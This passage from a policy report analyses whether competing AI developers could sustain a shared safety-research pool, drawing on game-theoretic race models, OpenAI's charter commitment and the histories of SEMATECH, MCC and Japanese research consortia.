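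Friendships and shared convictions among staff could have a similar effect. Axios reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition for an international system that could slow AI development. Researchers who feel that strongly may refuse to hide a safety finding, or may tell outsiders that their employer has hidden one. That would shorten *k* for the breaches that are otherwise hardest to detect. But the same ties make leaks and poaching easier, so managers may restrict what researchers can say.

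The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that both firms do better if both share. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are careful about safety get 1 each per round, and two who cut corners get 2 each. Over the whole game, a careful pair earn 59 each. A careless pair earn 68 each before allowing for the risk of losing everything, which builds up as they cut corners. Both players therefore do better by being careful only if that risk is above about 13%. If AI companies similarly earned more by all keeping their research secret than by all sharing it, a threat to stop sharing would not deter anyone.

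Even when the conditions for sharing hold, the firms may not share. If each expects the other to withhold in every quarter, neither gains by sharing, however patient they are. Rasmusen explains that this is a general feature of repeated games. Under the folk theorem, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and the game is likely to continue. The theory shows that a research pool could work, but it doesn't predict that it will. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accordingly treats lasting cooperation in AI development as a hypothesis.

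*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models AI developers under media scrutiny and finds that the same conditions can lead to lasting cooperation or to none, depending on the starting point. In one set of simulations, 38.6% of the starting points led to universal defection.

Laboratory experiments give a better idea of how often people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma. For the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used here, their estimates imply that about 43% of experienced players would share in the first round if the chance of another round were 50%, and about 75% if it were 90%. Sharing is not an equilibrium when the chance is below 50%. People also cooperated less when a lone cooperator had more to lose, although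 the condition δᵏ ≥ 0.5 does not include that loss. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that most people cooperate only when it is worthwhile even if they are very unsure what the other player will do.

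## How does a race for the lead change the incentives?

In a race, most of the reward goes to whoever reaches a milestone first, whereas in an ordinary market the company with the second-best product can still make money and may have the best one next year. For AI developers, the milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A company that believes most of the reward will go to the first developer to reach AGI will care more about its lead than about this year's sales.

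A race for the lead makes a research pool least attractive to the developer with the most to contribute. Suppose Firm A has ten safety findings and Firm B has four, three of which Firm A already knows. If they pool their research, Firm A learns one thing and Firm B learns seven. Say each new finding is worth 1 to the firm that learns it, and the pool also raises Firm B's chance of winning the race from 20% to 25%, lowering Firm A's chance by the same five percentage points. If winning is worth 10 more than losing, Firm A gains 1 from the new finding and loses 0.5 from its lower chance of winning, for a net gain of 0.5. If winning is worth 100 more, the lower chance costs Firm A 5, for a net loss of 4.

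*Against racing to AGI* argues that the case for racing overestimates what the winner would gain and underestimates the risks. But companies' incentives depend on what they believe about those gains and risks. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) describes a race-like dynamic that grew out of the split between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

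If the leader has little to learn from the others, they could offer it something else. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one line of technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. Their players are states, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies. Each period has four steps:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
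2. A player that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both players.
3. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
4. The player with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

In one example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a player who alone has it, or 0.45 to each player if both have it. The first player to reach transformative AI gains 1 in every later period, and the other player loses 4.

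Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either player breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The leader has a 40% chance of making a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, so the deal would last 25 periods on average.

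Both players can gain from this. The leader is certain to finish first and no longer has to worry about accidents caused by the laggard. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research.

The sharing deal enforces itself because the laggard never falls further behind. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again with as good a chance as it had at the beginning. Regular cash payments might not preserve this threat, because the gap would grow while the leader paid. Once the laggard was too far behind to race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing earlier, and a leader that foresaw that would never agree to pay. A single large payment would work even worse, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager did find some cases in which regular payments work and sharing does not.

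Whether the deal works depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. With a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather not share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has too little to lose.

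The Goldilocks effect depends on how much the ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, no gap leads the leader to share, and both players race. The leader may also share with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning if that laggard's accidents would be harmful enough. Firm A had the same reason earlier to help Firm B avoid a disaster.

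Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain with poor monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the secret research. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over, and the deal then collapses even though nobody cheated.

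They also point out that a leader can usually hide a discovery only by keeping it out of its products. This is less reassuring for safety research, because a company can use a better deception detector internally without anyone noticing.

One historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for joining. The results are disputed. Some studies found that countries which received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

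A research pool differs from the bargain because every member contributes knowledge and nobody promises restraint. A pool could let weaker members offer restraint in place of some knowledge, for example by agreeing not to build a particular kind of system. With three or more developers, though, Firm B's restraint is worth much less to Firm A if Firm C keeps racing. Such an agreement might also be illegal. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

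### Can knowing more about rivals be dangerous?

A pool might make a race more dangerous by showing members how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

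A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, *e* is the level of enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more, when there is less enmity and when they have fewer rivals.

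When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting precautions and would think the danger worth accepting. A team that leads by 1 or more can take full precautions without the risk of being overtaken.

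The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Importance of skill, μ | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when developers know nothing about capabilities, including their own. AI developers already know something about their own capabilities, so comparing the last two columns is more useful. Learning about rivals usually raises the risk, but can lower it when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last row.

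Stafford and Trager doubt that this result applies to AI in the near term. It rests on the assumptions that teams know exactly what they must do to beat one another, that being slightly ahead guarantees victory, and that the race is a single decision. In a race that unfolds over time, companies can use information about rivals to notice when someone breaks an agreement, which makes agreements possible.

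### Which pooled research reveals a company's position?

The dangerous information in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is about capability, and safety findings differ in how much of it they reveal.

A company reveals very little by explaining why averaging detectors fail on long inputs, especially if it demonstrates the failure on an old model. Sharing test results from an unreleased model reveals much more. The subject of a finding can also reveal a lot. For example, if Firm A reports a kind of deception that appears only in very large models, Firm B can infer that Firm A has trained such a model.

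By this standard, a pool of fundamental research may be safer than some of what developers already share. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's warnings about capabilities of concern show rivals roughly how far ahead a member is.

Sharing dual-use findings creates a different problem, because it can change the companies' positions as well as reveal them. If a shared method helped the runner-up cut the leader's advantage from 0.8 to 0.4, the risk of disaster would rise from 20% to 60%, assuming *e* is 1 and all capabilities are known.

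A pool could also make the race safer by reducing enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries as one way to do that. In the first row of the table, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 33% risk. If a pool revealed both teams' capabilities, the risk would rise to 42% if enmity stayed the same but fall to 23% if enmity halved. There is no good way to measure enmity between real companies, so the model can't predict which effect would be larger.

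### When does safe development spread?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best choice. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) instead assume that developers tend to copy whichever approach is earning more. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which takes time and money, or skips them and works *v* times as fast. The developers split a small profit each round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first gets a large prize, which developers share if they finish together. A developer that always skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

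When the prize is much larger than the profits along the way, the outcome depends on *v* and on the risk of disaster:

- If the risk is below 1 − 1/*v*, developers as a group earn more by skipping precautions, and unsafe development spreads.
- If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), they earn more by being careful, and safe development spreads.
- Between those two values, they would all earn more if everyone were careful, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

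The third case covers risks from 33% to 78% if skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and from 50% to 83% if it makes a developer twice as fast. A single careless developer wins the whole prize against careful rivals, so others copy it even when the risk is very high. These figures include only the developers' own gains and losses. Including harm to the public would make safe development desirable at much lower risks.

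Han and colleagues found that tit-for-tat, in which a developer starts out careful and then copies its rival, does not make safe development more common in a race for the lead. This is probably because the careless rival is already ahead by the time the developer responds.

They therefore added sanctions and rewards, both of which slow the developer that uses them. A careful developer could sanction a careless one by refusing to work with it, or reward another careful one by exchanging knowledge and staff. Sanctions can spread safe development, but they can also slow innovation more than is worthwhile. Rewards avoid that excessive slowdown and can make careful developers faster. A research pool that admitted only companies that took agreed precautions would use both, since careless companies would lose access to research that careful ones received.

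Group size also matters. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), each member of a group can give up some of its resources to follow a safety norm, and everyone may suffer a loss if too few do. A member is better off not contributing unless its own contribution decides whether the norm succeeds. In that case, it should contribute if it would give up less than the expected loss from failure. For example, if failure has a 40% chance of destroying half of what each member has, contributing up to 20% of its resources is worthwhile. Each contribution is more likely to be decisive in a small group, and LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that cooperation works best when there are few participants, contributions are small and the perceived risk is high. There are few frontier developers, which helps, but they may have to give up a lot to cooperate.

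### What do the newest race models add?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider companies that divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies makes each devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

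When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan reaches a similar result for countries in *The Suicide Region*. A catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't affect whether a country would rather lead or follow.

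In the Chicago model, if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) simplify the race further in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In their model, two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss from the added danger.

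Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace have even chances of winning, so each expects 60 if both go at the normal pace. If only one accelerates, it wins 80% of the time and expects 84, minus the shared cost. Before subtracting that cost, the temptation to accelerate is therefore 24.

Each country gets 60 if both stay at the normal pace. If the shared cost is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 74, and if both accelerate, each gets 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate. If the shared cost is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets only 44. Both can then stay at the normal pace, but only if each trusts the other to do so, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too.

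Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues until AGI arrives, with some income along the way. In the first example above, if each country keeps the same pace throughout, both will choose the normal pace only if each earns enough more per round when both go at that pace than it would by accelerating alone. The difference must be about 0.74 when AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, and 14 when the chance is 50%. If the race may end soon, the extra income has little time to outweigh the prize, just as the chance of an early end undermined sharing in the two-firm game.

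### Where the models disagree

The models disagree most clearly about the effect of a bigger prize, which makes cooperation harder in the RAND model but can make it possible in Stafford and Trager's. The difference comes from their assumptions. The RAND model has two equal countries that are each tempted to accelerate, and a bigger prize increases the temptation. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that expects to win anyway needs a reason to share, and it has one if losing would be bad enough. A consortium of developers that are almost level would probably be more like the RAND case.

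The models also differ on the effect of information about rivals. Armstrong and colleagues warn that knowing rivals' capabilities can encourage teams to cut precautions. Abraham and colleagues think countries need to be able to check one another's behaviour, because they will accelerate if they can't tell whether a rival has. These positions are compatible if companies can verify what a rival is doing without learning how good its best model is. In practice, an inspector who can verify a company's behaviour will often learn how good its best model is too.

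Threats of retaliation work in some of the models, but not in the one by Han and colleagues, who assume that the final prize is far larger than any income along the way. In the RAND model, such threats work mainly when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and income along the way matters. A company's beliefs about how close AGI is could therefore matter more than the consortium's rules.

None of these models has been tested on a real race to AGI, and only Stafford and Trager make the exchange of research central to their model. The models are more useful for identifying what could make a pool fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

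### Would shared safety results speed everyone up?

A pool that shares safety research could still make AI more dangerous if companies used the added safety to release models sooner. Suppose Firm A releases one model a year, each with a 4% chance of a serious accident. A shared finding lets it halve that risk. If it keeps the same schedule, the yearly risk falls to 2%. But if it was already satisfied with 4%, it could do half as much safety work and release two models a year at the old level of risk. The chance of at least one accident in a year would then be almost 8%.

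Companies could also do something in between. If Firm A halved the risk of each release and increased the number of releases by half, the yearly risk would still fall to about 3%. Accidents become more common only if the number of releases grows by a larger factor than the risk per release falls.

*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* argues formally that cooperation between developers leaves less time for safety research, because it makes their projects more valuable and so each developer reaches the point of release earlier. It proposes a fee on every act of cooperation to fund research on keeping AI under control. But if too much of that research also improved capabilities, more cooperation would make the problem worse.

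That argument concerns developers that share computing power, data and ideas about model design. A research pool would exclude most of these as engineering work, so the argument applies to the pool mainly through dual-use research. The dispute over RLHF, described earlier, is about whether such research has already had this effect once.

The objection is strongest when safety work determines the release date. If a company has a finished model and is waiting only for a reliable deception detector, getting one from a rival will bring the release forward. The objection is much weaker when the date depends on computing power or on when competitors release their own models. A company that will release in March regardless will release a safer model if it has the detector. The objection also assumes that the company would otherwise have waited, but it might have released the model with a worse detector.

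Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the more optimistic view. If a shared finding halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ, which lowers the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and all capabilities known, doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. The teams use only some of the benefit to compete. However, the model doesn't represent time, so it leaves out any harm from AI arriving before governments and the public are ready.

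In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies, but more dangerous when there are too many. A pool that saved its members from duplicating research would free up resources in a similar way. If the comparison holds, the objection should matter more to a consortium when many companies are racing.

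The objection calls for care with dual-use findings, but on balance it doesn't justify rejecting pooling altogether. Findings about where detectors fail, for instance, are more likely to delay a release than to hasten it, because the company learns that its model is less safe than it thought.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a leading rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI offered a more direct way to end a race. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

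The promise to join the leader addresses the period when cooperation is most fragile. Near the end of a race, the runner-up has little left to gain from future sharing and a large prize to win, so it has a strong reason to cut corners, and the leader has to respond. If the runner-up joins the leader, the pressure on both eases. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI statement, describes the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Another part was a cap on shareholders' returns, which limited what they could gain from winning.

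In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the clause would reduce the number of teams. If there are five teams, none knows anything about capabilities, enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2, removing one team lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%.

The clause would be hard to apply, though. OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, but rivals keep much of the evidence secret. Two companies could each believe that they were ahead and wait for the other to stop. The clause also binds only OpenAI, so a rival could accept its help without promising to help OpenAI in return.

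It is unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may go too far, because the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026 with the promise in it, and Altman did not say that the new principles replaced the Charter. But a rival would be unwise to count on a promise that OpenAI left out of its latest statement of principles.

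The new principles contain a weaker commitment. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment has no trigger and doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing. It fits the company's more recent behaviour. OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on safety measures in September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). For a research pool, the weaker commitment may be more useful than the original one, since members could share findings while still competing. But they would still be rewarded for finishing first, so they would still have a reason to withhold their most valuable findings as the end of the race approaches.

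## What happened when rivals pooled research?

In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers founded a research consortium called SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). Most were satisfied with it, but they would not share the know-how that gave each an edge over the others. In its second year, SEMATECH began shifting towards a less sensitive task, improving the machines that all its members bought.

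Two American consortia, SEMATECH and the older MCC, and a large group of Japanese consortia provide a test of the economic models described earlier. They researched products, not safety, so the parallels with AI are closest for dual-use research.

### SEMATECH's members, money and rules

Japan overtook the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that many people in both countries thought Japan's joint research projects of the late 1970s had helped a great deal. The US Defense Department also worried about relying on foreign chips for its weapons, and Congress agreed to help pay for an American consortium.

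SEMATECH's fourteen members included AT&T, IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of U.S. chipmaking capacity, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The consortium spent about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, set out the main rules:

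- Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.
- Members lent engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for between 6 and 30 months. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan.
- SEMATECH could not sell chips, and members could do whatever research they liked outside it.
- Members had two years' exclusive use of its results, after which other US firms could license them cheaply. Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year.
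- Only US-owned firms could join. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese company with an American subsidiary, which Irwin and Klenow identify as Hitachi and Flamm and Wang as NEC.
- A member could leave after giving two years' notice.

The dues favoured large companies. A firm with $20 million in chip sales would have paid 5% of that in dues, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium, and most said their companies had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford membership.

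The exclusivity rules made SEMATECH's results a club good for a year or two, but the rules didn't last. Equipment makers had to compete with Japanese suppliers worldwide and could not afford to turn customers away. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the one-year ban with a right for members to order new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. It also dropped the exclusive licences. One industry analyst warned GAO that non-members might then get as much out of SEMATECH as the companies paying for it.

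### Why members would not share their process know-how

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It would build an experimental factory where members could perfect new production methods together, which each member would then use in its own plants.

Chipmaking takes more than a hundred steps, and engineers often learn by trial and error how to get each one right. This process know-how, which counts as engineering work in this report, largely determines a factory's yield (the share of its chips that work). Two companies with the same machines can have very different yields, and the one with the higher yield makes each working chip more cheaply.

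SEMATECH changed its plan mainly because members were reluctant to share process technology critical to their market success, according to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998). They were reluctant even though all of them were losing ground to Japan.

SEMATECH also had practical problems. Its factory could not imitate mass production without making commercial chips, which its charter forbade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991). Members were spending far more on their own production methods than SEMATECH could. Their factories varied so much in quality that the most advanced methods would have been hard to pass on, as the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) explains.

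American companies that made chipmaking equipment were in trouble. According to GAO, the world's nine largest were all American in 1979, but by 1989 four of the top six were Japanese. An internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. If those suppliers failed, members would depend on Japanese companies for equipment.

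SEMATECH began paying equipment makers to improve existing machines and develop new ones. In 1991, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to these projects, up from less than $30 million in 1989, while its factory in Austin was partly empty.

SEMATECH's work with suppliers suited competing members much better than its original aims did. If a supplier made a more reliable machine, every member could buy it without revealing how they would use it. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) concludes that the original aims were hard to achieve, while the more modest ones produced significant tangible results.

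After the change, it was the suppliers who worried about leaks, because they competed with one another. SEMATECH therefore did most of the work at each supplier's site and generally let the supplier own any resulting inventions.

Members shared some knowledge about their processes and equipment, which they called "precompetitive". They often discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. This is encouraging for a research pool because it suggests that companies guard some knowledge that gives them no advantage. They can only find out which knowledge that is by talking to one another.

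### How the members learned to work together

SEMATECH had trouble finding a chief executive until Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel and co-inventor of the integrated circuit, took the job almost by default. According to MIT Technology Review (2011), his egalitarian style caused some chaos at first but limited bureaucracy and encouraged experiments.

*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) studied this period through observation, interviews and documents. It describes early disorder and ambiguity, followed by the growth of a moral community in which people and firms contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate, specific return. By contrast, the steelmakers' engineers discussed earlier helped only people who seemed likely to help them back.

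The engineers on loan to SEMATECH probably mattered as much as its leadership. Several executives told GAO that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through people, and the engineers took what they had learned back to their employers.

Accounts differ on how good the engineers lent to SEMATECH were. The Los Angeles Times reported that members would not commit their best ones. But executives on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, whose own companies had chosen the borrowed staff, rated their quality as "high" or "very high", and 14 of 19 returning engineers whom GAO interviewed called their time there valuable or very valuable. These accounts could both be true, since a company can send good engineers and still keep its best.

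SEMATECH also tried to improve relations with suppliers. In 1990 its members approved guidelines under which they would share plans with key suppliers and tell them how their machines performed in use. GAO later interviewed 26 supplier executives, and 23 said relations with the members had improved.

### Who left, and who kept paying?

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had strayed from developing better production processes towards giving grants to equipment companies. This shift made cooperation easier for most members but removed the reason others had joined.

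T. J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, which was not a SEMATECH member, objected to what he called "kick-back contracts", in which SEMATECH paid a supplier and part of the money went back to a member working with that supplier. SEMATECH said that 4% to 5% of the $160 million it had awarded in equipment contracts went back to members.

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended by mutual agreement in fiscal year 1996. The remaining members then paid more than before, which Flamm and Wang take as a sign that the companies found the consortium worthwhile. Intel had earlier estimated that it saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency, on contributions of about $17 million a year.

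SEMATECH also began working with foreign companies, including some from South Korea and Taiwan. The industry was about to adopt larger silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, and the new tools were likely to cost more than $10 billion to develop. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size, and both found that the cost outweighed the benefit of being first. According to Ham and colleagues, thirteen chipmakers from the United States, Europe and Asia therefore shared the work of testing the new tools, without public money. SEMATECH had begun because of national rivalry, but the need to share this large cost kept its members cooperating, and by 1999 it had become an international organisation.

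It is much less clear that SEMATECH rescued the American chip industry. The industry's recovery coincided with a fall in the dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors, where American firms were strong.

### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending by comparing members with non-members. Their financial data covered 71 American chip companies, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen founders, from 1970 to 1993.

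| | Research spending before 1988, share of sales | Research spending from 1988, share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

SEMATECH's members increased their research spending, but non-members increased theirs much more. Part of that difference could have come from new companies entering the industry, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its age, its spending the year before and industry conditions that year. They found that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points would mean that members together spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH.

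Members may have spent less on research because they stopped duplicating one another's work. Suppose that fourteen equal firms each pay 1% of sales into a pool and the government doubles the total. The pool then equals 28% of one firm's sales. If each pooled dollar is as useful to a member as θ dollars of its own research, the member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and know just as much. After dues, its total research spending falls by 28θ − 1 percentage points of sales. To produce the estimated drop of 1.4 points, each pooled dollar need only have replaced about nine cents of each member's own research (θ ≈ 0.086).

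Irwin and Klenow favour this explanation, under which the lower spending was a pure saving. But members might instead have spent less because they relied on one another, as in the earlier model where firms share results and set their own budgets. In that case they would have learned less overall. Measuring what members learned would distinguish the two explanations. Irwin and Klenow tried to do this using productivity, but the figures varied too much from year to year to be conclusive.

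Flamm and Wang add that lower spending does not show why firms joined, because joint planning can also reduce research, as in the earlier two-firm example. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the comparison is also limited because it measures only the gap between members and non-members, and SEMATECH may have affected both.

Flamm and Wang describe a stock market study that suggests who benefited. When SEMATECH announced technical progress, share prices rose for members that made chips and built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Prices barely moved for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. One possible reason is that competition made chipmakers pass much of the saving on to chip buyers.

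Chipmakers benefit from getting the same knowledge for less money, but whether AI safety benefits depends on how the companies use the savings. If Firms A, B and C stop running the same failed experiment and move those researchers to other safety problems, everyone gains. If they move the researchers to capability work, the pool may speed up AI development without adding to safety knowledge.

### What made Japanese consortia work

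SEMATECH is a single case, but *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) covers about 145 consortia that the Japanese government helped to organise between 1980 and 1992. The government usually paid part of the cost and encouraged members to share all their results.

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured success by counting patents. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the types of patent closest to each consortium's goals, and the two economists counted how many the members obtained before, during and after the project. They compared members with similar companies that had not taken part. They also counted the patents that Japanese firms took out in the United States, since firms did this only for their more promising ideas.

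They then tested three of the predictions described earlier:

- Consortia should do better when members can learn more from one another. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this by how similar the members' existing patents were. The prediction held up well, even when they compared the same firm's results in different consortia.
- Consortia should do worse when members compete for the same customers. They counted how often members met in 591 product markets. The results mostly pointed in the predicted direction, but the effect was not statistically reliable in their strictest tests.
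- Consortia should do better on basic research. Managers who had taken part rated how basic each project was, and the more basic projects had better results.

The weak result on rivalry offers AI developers little reassurance. The Japanese government often chose companies that were not direct competitors, so the study includes few groups whose members competed as fiercely as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

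Branstetter and Sakakibara found that a consortium's budget made little difference to its results, and they conclude that its design seems to matter more than its funding. The overall benefit was modest, and membership raised patenting by about 5% in their most careful comparison.

The timing of the patents suggests that some members defected by delaying disclosure. Members' lead in patenting over other firms shrank as the typical consortium neared its end and grew sharply afterwards. Until 1990, the consortium generally owned patents from joint work, so a company that waited to file could claim a discovery for itself. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies did this, but note that firms may instead have built on the joint research after it ended. Companies also told them that they often ran their own parallel research on technologies that looked commercially promising.

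*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that frequent participation in consortia raised both firms' research spending and their research productivity. SEMATECH's members appear to have reduced their research spending. The difference may come from the subsidies, the choice of members or the methods of the two studies.

### Why MCC's results went unused

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC, was closer to a pool of fundamental research than SEMATECH was. Ten American computer and chip companies planned it in 1982 and each paid $500,000 for shares, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*. They too feared Japanese competition. But MCC relied almost entirely on private money, and its projects in fields such as artificial intelligence had horizons of six to ten years.

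Companies soon began to leave MCC. In January 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* reported that three members, Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal, would drop out at the end of the year. MCC's separate programme on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, also lost members quickly. According to The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture*, the computer company NCR paid $100,000 to help found the programme, and a little over a year later NCR officials admitted that they had been hasty.

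MCC's members made little use of the research it produced. Werner (1994), who had been in charge of passing on the results of MCC's computer-aided design programme, describes the problem in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*. Results often stayed with the groups that members had set up to receive them and never reached product engineers. Researchers chose many projects to suit their own interests and considered too late who would use the results. MCC had promised benefits worth five or ten times what members paid, but many members felt they had not got their money back. By 1994 private funding had fallen to less than half of its peak of more than $60 million a year.

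The National Academies thought MCC's results were probably also harder to pass on because it hired many of its researchers from outside instead of borrowing them from members. This left MCC with fewer people who could return to a member company and explain a finding to their colleagues. SEMATECH had such people, although its members did not send their very best engineers.

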